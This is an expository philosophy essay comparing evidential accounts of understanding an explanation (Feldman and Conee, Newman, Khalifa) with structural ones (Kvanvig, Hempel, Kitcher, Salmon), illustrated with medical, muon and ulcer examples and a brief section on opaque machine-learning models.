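# Evidential and structural accounts of understanding an explanation

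## Understanding an explanation: the question and its terms

Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so by way of an explanation, rather than knowing only that it is so. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, as a medical example can illustrate. A patient asks her doctor why she has a fever. The doctor answers that she has a kidney infection, and that her immune system, in fighting it, releases chemical signals that make her brain keep her body hotter than usual.

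The patient may know what these sentences mean. She may also have reasons to believe the diagnosis, because a urine test came back positive and this doctor has been right before. And she may grasp how the infection produces the fever, and so see why a fever-reducing pill would cool her for some hours without treating the infection. A patient who trusts her doctor can have excellent reasons to believe the diagnosis but no idea how trouble in one organ could heat the whole body. Another patient, who has read some physiology, can follow the mechanism but have no reason to think that her problem is an infection rather than a reaction to a new medicine. Does understanding the explanation consist in knowing what it means, having reasons to believe it, or grasping how the infection produces the fever?

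In *An Evidentialist Account of Explanatory Understanding*, the philosopher Mark Newman holds that understanding an explanation takes more than knowing what its sentences mean. His example is the sinking of the Titanic. The hull's steel plates could bend under the blow from the iceberg, but the rivets that joined them could not hold. The rivet heads popped off, the seams split, and six compartments flooded on a ship that could survive the flooding of four. Someone can know what each of those sentences means without grasping that the impact produced the force that parted the plates, or that the parted plates let the water in. Newman calls knowing what the sentences mean "linguistic understanding" and distinguishes it from explanatory understanding.

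Having reasons to believe is a more serious but disputed candidate. In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) imagines a woman in a coffee shop whose knee jostles the table and spills her coffee. A person who hears of this from a reliable witness knows that the coffee spilled because of the jostling. Grimm argues only that someone could know this and still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. It takes some effort to imagine such a person, since nearly everybody has handled a cup. The fever patient is a more natural example, because she may know nothing about kidneys and body temperature beyond what the doctor told her.

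### The parts of an explanation

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what explains it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel borrows an example from John Dewey, who took glass tumblers out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate, and saw soap bubbles swell out from under the rims and then shrink back. The behaviour of the bubbles is the explanandum. The explanans contains particular facts (the tumblers were hot, they trapped cool air, soapy water sealed the gap at the rim) and general laws about how gases expand when they warm. In Hempel's model of this kind of explanation, the explanandum follows logically from the explanans. We understand why the bubbles swelled because we see that, given those facts and laws, they had to.

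An explanatory hypothesis is the claim that a given explanans is the true explanation of the explanandum. This is a stronger claim than that the explanans is true. The patient could have a kidney infection while her fever comes entirely from her new medicine. The urine test would then be good evidence for the infection, but the hypothesis that the infection explains her fever would still be false.

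Hempel also allowed for potential explanations, which have everything an explanation needs except that their statements may not be true. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, and Hempel accepted that their theory had explained certain aspects of combustion in this potential sense. Whether an explanans would explain the explanandum if it were true is therefore a separate question from how strongly the evidence supports it.

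### Two kinds of why-question

A "why" question can be a request for an explanation of something or for reasons to believe it. Hempel called the first kind explanation-seeking and the second kind reason-seeking, or epistemic. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses takes it for granted that they do and wants to know what makes it so. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks "Why should that be so?" does not take this for granted and wants the forecaster's reasons for believing it.

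Sometimes the two questions have different answers. A falling barometer is a good reason to believe that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm. The drop in air pressure that moves the needle is part of the weather that brings the storm, but the needle is not. Hempel gives a medical example. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, and a doctor who sees them can predict a high fever. We would not want to say that the patient ran the fever because he had the spots. But Hempel did not think the example decisive. He suggested that a local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. In that case, "spots are always followed by measles" would not be a law, so it could not support an explanation of his type.

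Hempel did think that a good answer to an explanation-seeking question always supplies a potential answer to the epistemic one. If the infection and the laws of physiology show that a fever had to follow, they are also grounds for believing that there is a fever. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with the case of paresis, a disease that only syphilis causes but that few people with syphilis ever develop. A doctor can apparently explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, although nobody who knew of the syphilis should have expected the paresis. Hempel replied that the syphilis alone explains nothing here, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning the Irish sweepstakes. This reply is consistent, but it rejects explanations of a sort that doctors do give and patients accept.

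Nobody in this exchange disputed that evidence for a claim may not explain why it is true. Hempel noted that careful measurement gives excellent grounds for believing that the orientation of the earth's magnetic field varies from day to night, without explaining why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most theorists of explanation agree that a set of claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing.

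Reasons to believe may still have a place in understanding, despite the barometer example. One can ask the epistemic question about any statement. If it is asked about the explanandum (why believe that the patient has a fever?), the answer is the thermometer reading, and nobody thinks that reading a thermometer amounts to understanding a fever. If it is asked about the explanatory hypothesis (why believe that the infection is producing the fever?), the answer has to include the urine test, the timing of the symptoms and the absence of other likely causes. Philosophers who tie understanding to evidence mean evidence for the explanatory hypothesis.

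The fever itself may be part of that evidence. Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the occurrence of the explanandum is an indispensable part of the only evidence for something in the explanans. Astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, and the lines may be their only evidence that those elements are there. This explanation is not circular, because someone who asks why the lines appear already accepts that they do. The argument would be circular if an astronomer used it to prove that the lines exist.

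### Evidence as part of understanding and evidence as a way to it

Hardly anyone denies that evidence helps people understand things, but accounts differ on how it helps. Evidence is a precondition of understanding if a person needs it to reach understanding, as a baker needs an oven to make bread. It is a constituent of understanding if having it is part of the understanding itself, as flour is part of the bread.

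Suppose the patient first came to the right explanation because her doctor walked her through the tests. A year later she has forgotten every test and could not say why anyone should believe the diagnosis, but she can still work through how the infection raised her temperature. She understands less than she did if evidence is a constituent of understanding, but just as much if it is only a precondition.

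Arguments about evidence often bear on only one of these claims. Scientists could never have found the right explanation of fever without experiments, but this shows at most that evidence is a precondition. If someone once had good evidence, has lost it, and seems to understand as well as ever, that is a counterexample only to the constituent claim. To threaten both claims, a critic needs an example of someone who understands but never had any evidence.

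Requirements on where a person's grasp came from are harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Duncan Pritchard's view that one must come by an accurate grasp in the right way, so a story that somebody made up to deceive you does not give you understanding, even if it happens to be correct. This history seems to me to be part of what makes the present state count as understanding, much as a banknote is genuine partly because of who printed it, though the requirement can look like a precondition because it concerns the past.

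### Truth, luck and the two families of theories

Factivity is the requirement that what is understood be true, or nearly so. If the patient's fever comes from her medicine, she does not understand why she has it on a factive view, however well she follows the story about her kidney. Most philosophers accept factivity for understanding why, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. The article gives Pritchard's example of a man who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring started.

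The phrase "understanding an explanation" can obscure the difference between following an explanation and understanding why something happens. Grimm observes that we speak of people understanding phlogiston theory, and Joseph Priestley, who defended it, surely did, in that he could follow its explanations. But if understanding why things burn is factive, phlogiston theory did not give him that understanding, because phlogiston does not exist. A case of someone easily following a false explanation is therefore not yet a case of explanatory understanding.

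In cases of epistemic luck, a justified belief is true only by accident, as in Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two urine samples, so the patient was diagnosed with a kidney infection from a stranger's result, but she happens to have one too. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it. Most philosophers would still deny that she knows, but it is much less settled whether she understands.

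Evidential and structural accounts are two families of theories. Evidential accounts hold that understanding an explanation consists in knowing it or believing it with good support. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for instance, identify understanding why something is so with knowing propositions that state an explanation of it. Structural accounts hold that understanding an explanation consists in grasping the relations that make it explanatory, and Jonathan Kvanvig is among those who treat this grasp as central. Theories within a family can differ considerably. Some theorists use "grasping" to mean that a person sees logical connections among her own beliefs, while others mean that she recognises causes in the world, and an objection to one of these views may not apply to the other.

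The labels also do not fit every author neatly. Newman calls his account evidentialist, but he requires both a justified representation of a correct explanation and the ability to connect the explanation's steps by correct inferences.

### Opaque models

The question becomes more complicated when the answer comes from a computer model that nobody can follow, usually a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers for a large set of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put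 the typical number of weights in the millions, and in the largest networks in the trillions. They add that such a model, unlike an ordinary scientific one, has no explicit representation of physical quantities. For example, a network trained on hospital records might take in a patient's age, pulse and blood counts and output a probability that she has a bacterial infection, but nobody could point to a part of the network that represents the infection.

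Opacity is a person's lack of knowledge of the facts about a process that matter for assessing or explaining its results. The definition comes from Paul Humphreys's work on simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), and Buijsman and Durán apply it to machine learning. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A network may therefore be more opaque to a doctor than to the engineer who built it, and it may be less opaque to both of them next year. Humphreys calls a process "essentially opaque" to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all of those elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

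A process can be opaque in this sense even if nothing about it is secret. A hospital could print out every weight in its network, and a doctor who read them all might still not know what about the patient raised the probability. Whether a process is opaque depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. Taken strictly, the word "all" in his definition makes an ordinary digital thermometer opaque to most of its owners, who still learn their temperature from it. Humphreys mentions the old question of whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

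That question separates understanding a model from understanding the world with a model. John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes up. A good map of Manhattan is normally a vehicle, because people use it to understand how the streets are laid out. They can also make the map itself their object and study its colours and lettering, but that is a different inquiry. Buijsman and Durán report a parallel distinction, from Srećković and colleagues, between explaining how a machine-learning model reached a prediction and explaining the phenomenon it predicts.

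A doctor may ask why the network gave her patient a 90 per cent probability of infection, while the patient asks why she has a fever. A high white-cell count could fully answer the doctor's question without answering the patient's, because the count is evidence of her fever but doesn't cause it, much as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm. Whether the network could still help somebody answer the patient's question depends partly on what connects it to the workings of her body. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that a lack of evidence for that connection, which she calls link uncertainty, is a greater obstacle than opacity.

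## Evidential accounts: understanding as supported belief in an explanation

To determine whether the fever patient has good reason to believe her diagnosis, an evidential account needs a theory of good reasons. The best-known candidate is Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's, which they developed for beliefs in general and later applied to understanding.

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, argue that the quality of a person's evidence determines which beliefs are justified for her. They state this as a principle, EJ: believing, disbelieving or suspending judgment about a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence she has then. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that fits the belief that something green is in front of her. Nobody has evidence that favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd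 number, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. Anyone who has tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour.

In *Some Virtues of Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (2005) say that a person's evidence consists of mental states that give her reasons for belief, such as perceptions, memories, and beliefs that are themselves supported. An unread test result in a laboratory is therefore not yet part of a patient's evidence. How well a belief is supported depends on all of her evidence. A positive urine test supports the diagnosis, but much less so if she also remembers that the laboratory has been mixing up its samples.

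On Feldman and Conee's view, how a person came by her evidence makes no difference to whether her belief is justified. Hilary Kornblith objects with the case of a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and is too full of his own success to hear a senior colleague's devastating criticism. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really noticed nothing, his evidence is the same as before the talk, so his belief is as justified as it was, even though he behaved badly as an inquirer.

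Feldman and Conee hold that even a modest balance of evidence in favour of a proposition justifies believing it, but that knowledge requires evidence that supports the proposition beyond all reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal courts. A fever and an aching back might justify the patient in believing that she has a kidney infection, but she would need something like the urine test to know it.

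She must also believe it for the right reasons. If she has seen the test result but believes the diagnosis because of her horoscope, her belief fits her evidence but is not, in Feldman and Conee's term, well-founded. They concede that it is hard to say exactly what it takes to believe something on the basis of one's evidence, but they add that every theory of justification has this difficulty, because it has to distinguish the patient who trusts the test from the one who trusts the horoscope.

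### From knowing to understanding

Newman turns what Conee and Feldman wrote about understanding in 2011 into a principle he labels EU. According to EU, a person understands why some fact obtains if and only if she knows an explanation of it. Newman formulated the principle to test it and rejects it as it stands, but it is the simplest statement of the evidential view.

Knowing the explanation requires more than a well-founded belief in it. The infection must actually be causing the fever, and the patient must not be right merely by luck. Conee and Feldman, like most philosophers, add this second condition to exclude Gettier cases.

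EU makes evidence part of understanding, so a patient who lost all her reasons to believe the diagnosis would lose her understanding too. This would seldom happen, because people who forget the details of their evidence usually keep some of it. She may forget the details of the tests but remember that a doctor ran some and was sure of the result. Feldman and Conee allow that such memories can be evidence, but admit they cannot say in general which stored memories count.

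Guessing the right explanation doesn't seem to be enough for understanding, which is a reason to count evidence as part of it. Suppose a neighbour tells the patient, as soon as her temperature rises, that it must be her kidneys. He is right, and he knows a good deal about how infections cause fevers. But he has told everyone with a fever this winter that it must be their kidneys. Most of us would hesitate to say that he understands why this patient is ill. He has a true explanation and can follow it, but he has no reason to think it explains her fever.

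The view is also simple. If understanding why is a kind of knowing, philosophers can explain it with what they already know about knowledge and explanation, without adding a mental state called "grasping". Paulina Sliwa defends the general claim that all understanding is knowing. Miloud Belkoniene also ties explanatory understanding to justification. Justification is a weaker requirement than knowledge, so someone who requires only justification can say that the patient understands even if her laboratory result came from a stranger's sample.

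### The muon example

Newman tests EU on an explanation harder than the one for a fever. Muons are unstable particles that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. A muon at rest lasts about 2.2 microseconds on average. Even at almost the speed of light, it would travel only about 660 metres in that time, yet muons reach the ground. In Newman's example the journey takes 333 microseconds, about 150 times the average lifetime of a muon at rest.

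The explanation comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Observers who move relative to each other can measure different times between the same two events. The proper time between two events is the time measured by an observer for whom both happen in the same place. For the birth and decay of a muon, that is an observer travelling with the muon, who measures 2.2 microseconds. Someone on the ground sees the muon rush past and measures a longer time:

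Δt = Δt0 / √(1 − u²/c²)

Δt0 is the proper time, Δt is the time measured from the ground, u is the muon's speed and c is the speed of light. Newman's muons travel at 0.999978 times the speed of light, so u²/c² is about 0.999956. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.000044, whose square root is about 0.00663. Dividing 2.2 microseconds by 0.00663 gives about 332 microseconds, which is within half a per cent of the time the journey takes. (Newman's chapter omits the root sign. Without it the lifetime would come out at about 50,000 microseconds, so this is plainly a slip.)

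Suppose a student reads this explanation in a good physics textbook and believes every sentence. She has strong evidence, because she knows the book is reliable, but she has only a faint idea of what a reference frame is or what "proper time" implies. Under EU as it stands, she understands why muons reach the ground. Newman thinks this is wrong, since she may not "have a clue what is going on."

To fix EU, he borrows an example that Feldman used for a different purpose. An expert bird-watcher and a novice are looking at a scarlet tanager, and both believe that it is one. Only the expert's belief is justified, because only she has the background beliefs needed to classify what she sees. She need not go through them consciously. She has absorbed rules about shape and colouring over years of correct identifications, and the bird strikes her as a tanager. Feldman suggests that her feeling of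 certainty helps justify her belief, and that without it the identification might be only a hunch.

Newman therefore adds a condition, BB, that a person knows a proposition only if she has background beliefs that enable her to categorise its content. A stronger version, BB*, requires that she also use these beliefs appropriately, so that her way of categorising the content seems to her to provide the best explanation of her evidence. Under this condition, the textbook student does not know the explanation of the muons' survival, and EU no longer implies that she understands it.

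The evidentialist can fairly say that the background beliefs are themselves evidence, so requiring them does not add comprehension to the definition of knowledge as a separate condition. The student has a single reason to believe the explanation, which is that the textbook is reliable. A physicist has that reason too, and she can also put the numbers into the formula and see that the result agrees with the length of the journey. If a printer had dropped the root sign, the physicist would notice that the lifetime was 150 times too long, while the student would go on believing the formula as printed. Following an explanation step by step is often a way of checking it, so some of what looks like the physicist's better comprehension is better evidence.

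It is harder to say how much background a person needs. Newman argues that a modest amount is too little for understanding, but a large amount is too much to demand for knowledge. This is one reason he gives up the simple form of EU. Another is that a student who learned the right explanation from an unreliable book seems to him to understand it just as well as one who learned it from a reliable book.

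### Khalifa's comparative theory

Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, also identifies understanding with knowledge of an explanation, but he has a different theory of what makes the knowledge good. *EMU Defended* begins with a formula close to EU: someone understands why p if and only if there is some q that she knows to explain p. Khalifa breaks this down into knowing that the explanans is true, that the explanandum is true, and what the explanatory link between them is. The patient has to know that she has an infection, that she has a fever, and that the infection raises her temperature through chemical signals to the brain. Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities, but he thinks they are the same ones that go into knowing a correct explanation, such as being able to design an experiment and interpret its results.

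That formula is only a first approximation, because understanding comes in degrees. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Khalifa imagines Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and Bill, her first-year student. We might say that both understand why the sky is blue, although Bill has only a tiny fraction of Susan's information. Khalifa therefore asks what makes one person's understanding better than another's. His scale starts very low, according to Henk de Regt and Anna Höhl's review of the book, which quotes the main definitions. A person has minimal understanding of why p if she believes that q explains p and that belief is approximately true. She needs no evidence. The guessing neighbour would therefore have minimal understanding of the patient's fever, which softens the verdict that he does not understand it.

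There are two ways to do better than the minimum. One is to grasp more of what Khalifa calls the explanatory nexus, which is the set of correct explanations of a fact together with the relations between them. An explanation is correct only if the explaining factor makes a difference to the fact it explains, usually in the sense that if the factor had been different, the fact would have been too. To see why the relations matter, suppose two people both know that the infection and the chemical signals help to explain the fever. The person who knows that the infection raises the temperature through the signals understands the fever better than the person who thinks they are separate causes that happened to occur together. A person's grasp of the nexus is more complete if it includes more explanations and relations, more important ones, or more detail about them.

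The other way to understand better is to bring one's grasp closer to scientific knowledge. Khalifa calls the procedure for doing this scientific explanatory evaluation, and Petri Ylikoski (2019), in another review of the book, lists its three steps as consideration, comparison and belief-formation. An inquirer considers several plausible explanations, compares them using the best available methods and evidence, and uses the comparison to guide what she believes.

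In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, Khalifa (2013) describes how an inquirer typically compares potential explanations. She works out what evidence there would be if each were true, then looks at the actual evidence. She eliminates an explanation when significant evidence that it led her to expect is missing. If all goes well, only correct explanations remain.

The patient's doctor might consider a kidney infection, a reaction to the new medicine, and influenza. If she has a kidney infection, there should be bacteria in her urine. If the medicine caused the fever, it should have started after the first dose. If she has influenza, a nasal swab should probably be positive. Suppose the urine contains bacteria, the swab is negative, and the patient remembers shivering the night before she took the first pill. The shivering counts heavily against the medicine. The negative swab makes influenza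 less likely but does not exclude it, because such tests miss some cases. Evidence often shifts the odds without eliminating a rival explanation, and statisticians can measure the shift as the weight of evidence.

The procedure is meant to make the resulting belief safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. Khalifa defines scientific knowledge of an explanation as a belief that is safe because of scientific explanatory evaluation. Ylikoski derives from the theory several measures of how close a person comes to this standard, including how many plausible rival explanations she has considered, how many she has compared by scientific criteria, how good those criteria are, and how safe and accurate her resulting beliefs are.

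Khalifa's standard convincingly explains why we often learn so little from being told an explanation. Khalifa describes two people whose houses have caught fire while guests on their way to a costume party stand nearby dressed as firefighters. Tommy can tell the real firefighters from the guests, but he would believe any explanation a real one gave him, right or wrong. Mira can't tell who is a firefighter, but she can recognise the correct explanation of the fire whoever offers it. Khalifa thinks that Mira clearly understands why her house burned, but that it is an open question whether Tommy understands why his did.

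The patient who simply trusts her doctor is in Tommy's position. She may know that the infection is causing her fever, but she could not tell this explanation from a false one. Khalifa still allows that people can gain understanding from testimony. They gain more when the speaker better enables them to evaluate explanations for themselves, so a doctor who explains why the medicine is not causing the fever gives the patient more understanding than one who only names the disease.

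### Why Khalifa is not an evidentialist

Khalifa gives evidence a large role in understanding but does not share Conee and Feldman's theory of justification, and Newman remarks that Khalifa's "explanatory reliabilism" is not a form of evidentialism. For Conee and Feldman, whether a belief is justified depends entirely on the believer's mental states. Two people with the same evidence are justified in believing the same things, even if one of them is massively deceived. Whether a belief is safe, by contrast, depends partly on the world around the believer.

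In a hypothetical case, two doctors in different towns have the same test results, consider the same rival explanations, reason in the same way and correctly diagnose a kidney infection. But in one of the towns, unknown to anyone, a new illness has begun to spread that produces exactly the same results. Conee and Feldman would say that the two beliefs are equally justified. By Khalifa's standard, the doctor in the town with the new illness has a less safe belief and so, other things equal, understands her patient's fever less well. Conee and Feldman could agree that she lacks knowledge, but they would have to appeal to the separate condition against luck.

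The two theories also differ on the physicist who did not hear the criticism. Conee and Feldman judge his belief by the evidence he has, however carelessly he inquired. Khalifa considers how he arrived at the belief. A physicist who never takes in the objections to his theory has probably not compared it properly with its rivals, so his understanding is worse than it could be, even if the theory is true.

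Feldman and Conee argue against theories that make justification depend on a generally reliable process. If a fool joins a meeting of Mensa, most of the beliefs in the room will still be true, but that does not support his false ones. Similarly, they argue, a process's tendency to produce true beliefs is no reason to think that a particular belief is true. The argument has less force against Khalifa than against a theory based only on a process's record of success. When an inquirer rules out the medicine as the cause of a fever because the fever came before the first pill, she has a reason that bears on this explanation of this fever.

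### Degrees of understanding

EU alone does not explain why understanding comes in degrees, since a person either knows an explanation or does not. It can explain this if we allow that people can know more or less of an explanation, and on better or worse evidence. Christoph Kelp, who also takes understanding to be knowledge, measures a person's understanding of a subject by how close it comes to the most comprehensive and best-connected knowledge of that subject anyone could have. Khalifa starts from the least understanding a person can have and reaches much the same view.

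For Khalifa, whether we say outright that someone understands something depends on how close to the ideal the situation requires her to be. He says he understands why his car moves well enough to drive it around Vermont, but not by the standards of a repair shop. One person may have a very accurate explanation but a weak grasp of the evidence for it, while another has a less accurate explanation but knows exactly what supports it. Khalifa accepts that there may then be no fact about who understands better, unless the context makes one dimension more important. This seems right, since we would not know how to rank a medical student who has memorised the mechanism of fever against an old nurse who can reliably tell one cause of fever from another.

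The theory is less informative about what people have a better grasp of. Ylikoski complains that Khalifa says little about explanation and even less about the relations between explanations, although both are central to his account. As a result, the theory gives no way to weigh, for example, an explanation's accuracy against its generality. Khalifa leaves these matters open on purpose so that people with different views of explanation can accept his account, but this makes his account of understanding less detailed.

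### Why scientists test explanations

If understanding improves as one rules out rival explanations, that would explain why scientists value controlled experiments. Khalifa makes the point with James Woodward's account of an ideal intervention, which is a change to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first. Suppose researchers want to know whether a medicine causes fever, and they toss a coin to decide whether each volunteer takes the medicine or a dummy pill.

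For this to be an ideal intervention, the toss alone has to determine who takes the medicine. If doctors could give the medicine to the sickest volunteers, the illness might explain the fevers. The toss also has to affect the volunteers' temperatures only through the medicine, so the others need a dummy pill in case taking any pill has an effect. And the toss must have no connection with other causes of fever, such as infections. Each condition removes a rival explanation of any difference in temperature between the two groups. Few real experiments fully meet these conditions, which Woodward treats as an ideal to approach.

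Experiments that lead scientists to the right explanation may be only a precondition for understanding it. The evidential account has an advantage only where scientists already have the right explanation and keep testing it. Khalifa's main historical example is of this kind. In the late 1960s physicists were firing electrons at protons and measuring how the electrons scattered. James Bjorken proposed scaling laws that explained the pattern, but in Khalifa's view they did not yet give physicists understanding. The laws did not describe what was happening inside the proton, and there was not enough experimental evidence for them. Richard Feynman then proposed that the proton consists of smaller particles, which he called partons and which physicists later identified with quarks. Understanding improved again when physicists compared his model with its rivals and found that it did better.

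De Regt and Höhl are not persuaded, and quote the physicist Emmanuel Paschos, who complained that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means". They read this as a wish for something intelligible rather than for more tests. Feynman's model made the scattering much easier to picture. Khalifa thinks such pictures are useful because they help physicists evaluate explanations. The episode does not decide between these views, because the model that physicists found easier to picture also did better in the comparison.

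### Why a neat falsehood is not enough

For much of the twentieth century, doctors thought most stomach ulcers occurred because stress made the stomach produce more acid, which ate through the lining. Each step followed from the one before, and patients could easily understand the explanation in the sense of following it. But it was wrong about most ulcers, which turned out to involve a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. When doctors killed the bacterium with antibiotics, the ulcers usually didn't come back, which nobody would have expected if stress and acid were the whole explanation. Khalifa uses the history of ulcers to illustrate how understanding improves as explanations become safer.

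An evidential account implies that the earlier doctors did not understand why most of their patients had ulcers, because nobody can know a false explanation. Any account that requires truth, including a structural one, implies the same. Before the tests, the explanation about the patient's kidneys and the one about her medicine may be equally coherent, though only one is true. If she picks the right one because she likes the sound of it, a requirement of evidence distinguishes her from the doctor who ran the tests, but a requirement of truth does not.

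On this account, understanding requires a true explanation, so Khalifa says that scientists like Priestley, who explained burning by phlogiston, were at best on the right track and did not have full scientific understanding. De Regt and Höhl object that so many past theories have proved false that ours may prove false too, in which case we may have no scientific understanding at all. An evidentialist can accept this possibility, just as we accept that we may be wrong about things we think we know.

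Newton is a more difficult case. Physicists no longer think his theory of gravitation is strictly true, but it is hard to believe he had no understanding of why the planets move as they do. Khalifa requires only approximate truth, but the explanation itself has to meet that standard, so it is not enough that Newton's predictions of the planets' orbits are very nearly right. Newton's explanation is that a force pulls the planets toward the sun. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity there is no such force, and it is not obvious how a claim that something exists can be nearly true if it does not.

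## Structural accounts: understanding as grasp of how an explanation fits together

The physics student who trusts her textbook has good evidence for its explanation of why muons reach the ground, but only a faint idea of how the explanation works. Structural theorists think she lacks a grasp of how the parts of the explanation relate to one another, and that more evidence of the same kind would not give her one. She could find ten more reliable textbooks that agree with the first and still not see what a muon's speed has to do with how long it lasts.

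According to Kvanvig (2009), in *The Value of Understanding*, we judge whether someone knows something by looking at her evidence, how reliable her sources are, and whether she is right only by accident. To judge whether she understands, we look at how far she grasps the logical, probabilistic and explanatory relationships among the pieces of information she has. The fever patient might grasp all three kinds of relationship. If the infection alone is causing her fever, it follows logically that stopping her new medicine will not cure the fever. Pain in her back makes a kidney infection more probable than influenza. The infection explains the fever, through the chemical signals.

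Kvanvig holds that a person understands an explanation only if they already grasp how its parts are connected. It is not enough for the connections to exist or for the person to be able to work them out with a little thought. Someone who has read about infections in one chapter and body temperature in another, but has never connected the two, has all the information needed but does not yet understand fever.

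Kvanvig is mainly interested in objectual understanding, the understanding of a subject or system, such as fever in general or the theory of proofs. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, reads him as giving the same basic account of understanding why something is so, with one restriction. To understand why the patient has a fever, a person must grasp some explanatory relationship. To understand a system, she must grasp its explanatory relationships if it has any, but if it has none, grasping the logical and probabilistic ones may be enough.

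Kvanvig admits that "know" and "understand" are often interchangeable in ordinary speech, and says that if they turned out to be synonyms he would need other terms for the two achievements he has in mind. Because his view is about these achievements rather than how people use words, it is hard to refute with examples of what people say. He cannot rely on such examples either, so he has to show that a grasp of relationships does something that supported belief does not.

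### Two meanings of "form"

The claim that understanding depends on the form or structure of an explanation can refer to the structure of the explanation itself or to how it is organised in the mind of the person who understands it. In a written mathematical proof, some lines follow from others and the last line is the theorem, whether or not anybody reads it. A mathematician who understands the proof also has something organised in her mind, but it need not be a copy of the page, and she may not remember a single line word for word. A structural account therefore has to specify what relations make a set of statements an explanation, and how a person's mind is related to them when she understands it.

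Philosophers of science have mostly worked on the structure of explanations, but they disagree about what that structure is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaegwon Kim distinguished two kinds of theory: those on which we grasp relations among our beliefs, such as one statement following from another, and those on which we grasp relations in the world, such as one event causing another. Hempel's theory is of the first kind, and most of his successors moved towards the second.

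### Laws, patterns and causes

Hempel's explanations, as Philip Kitcher summarises the account in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, are arguments with at least one law of nature among their premises. For the patient's fever, such an argument might run:

- Whenever immune cells release enough of certain chemical signals, a healthy brain raises the body's temperature.
- An infection in this patient's kidney has made her immune cells release enough of those signals.
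- Her brain is healthy in this respect, and she has taken nothing that blocks its response.
- Therefore her temperature has risen.

Grasping the form of this explanation means seeing that the last statement follows from the others. The law connects the woman's infection to her temperature, which would otherwise be two unconnected facts about her.

An argument can have this form and still not explain anything. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills are not the reason. An argument can also run from effect to cause. If the amount of chemical signal exactly determined the patient's temperature, a doctor could calculate either one from the other, but the fever would not explain why the patient's immune cells released the signal.

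Hempel himself saw another difficulty, about explaining laws rather than events. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out in a footnote to *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that one can join Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Boyle's law of gases with an "and". Kepler's laws follow from the combination, which is itself lawlike, but nobody would say it explains them.

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman argued that a real explanation unifies, and that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of regularities we have to accept without explanation. *Explanation = Unification?* formulates his theory as the claim that a law explains several others precisely when it reduces the number of independently acceptable laws. Suppose doctors had learned separately that influenza, malaria and kidney infections all bring fever. Writing the three findings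 in one sentence would still leave them with three things to accept, since evidence about malaria is not evidence about kidney infections. If they then discovered that all three illnesses act on the brain through the same kind of signal, they would have only one thing to accept.

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, also identified explanation with unification, but he counted patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it and instructions for filling them. The fever pattern might be "X makes immune cells release the signals; the signals make the brain raise the temperature; so a person with X has a fever." The instructions say that X must be something the immune system responds to. Influenza, malaria, a kidney infection and some vaccines all fit. The best set of patterns yields as many accepted conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible,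 and an argument explains if it fits a pattern in that set.

One objection to this scoring system is that the pattern "X; therefore X" would score highly, since it yields every accepted statement. Kitcher replied that a pattern has to be stringent as well as productive, and this one places no restriction on what may go into the blank. The problem of direction is harder for him to answer. A pattern that derives the signals from the temperature would cover exactly as many patients as one that derives the temperature from the signals. Kitcher argued that backward patterns unify less once we count everything else they would have to cover, but critics doubt that this works in every case.

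Salmon instead proposed at first, as Michael Strevens describes the view, that an explanation is a table of statistical information. For the fever, the table would give the probability of a high temperature among people with kidney infections, among people without them, and among both groups after they take various medicines. In his birth-control example, the explanation would leave out the pills because they make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. But statistics alone do not distinguish a cause from a mere sign, and by 1984 Salmon had concluded that statistical relations matter to explanation mainly as evidence of causal ones.

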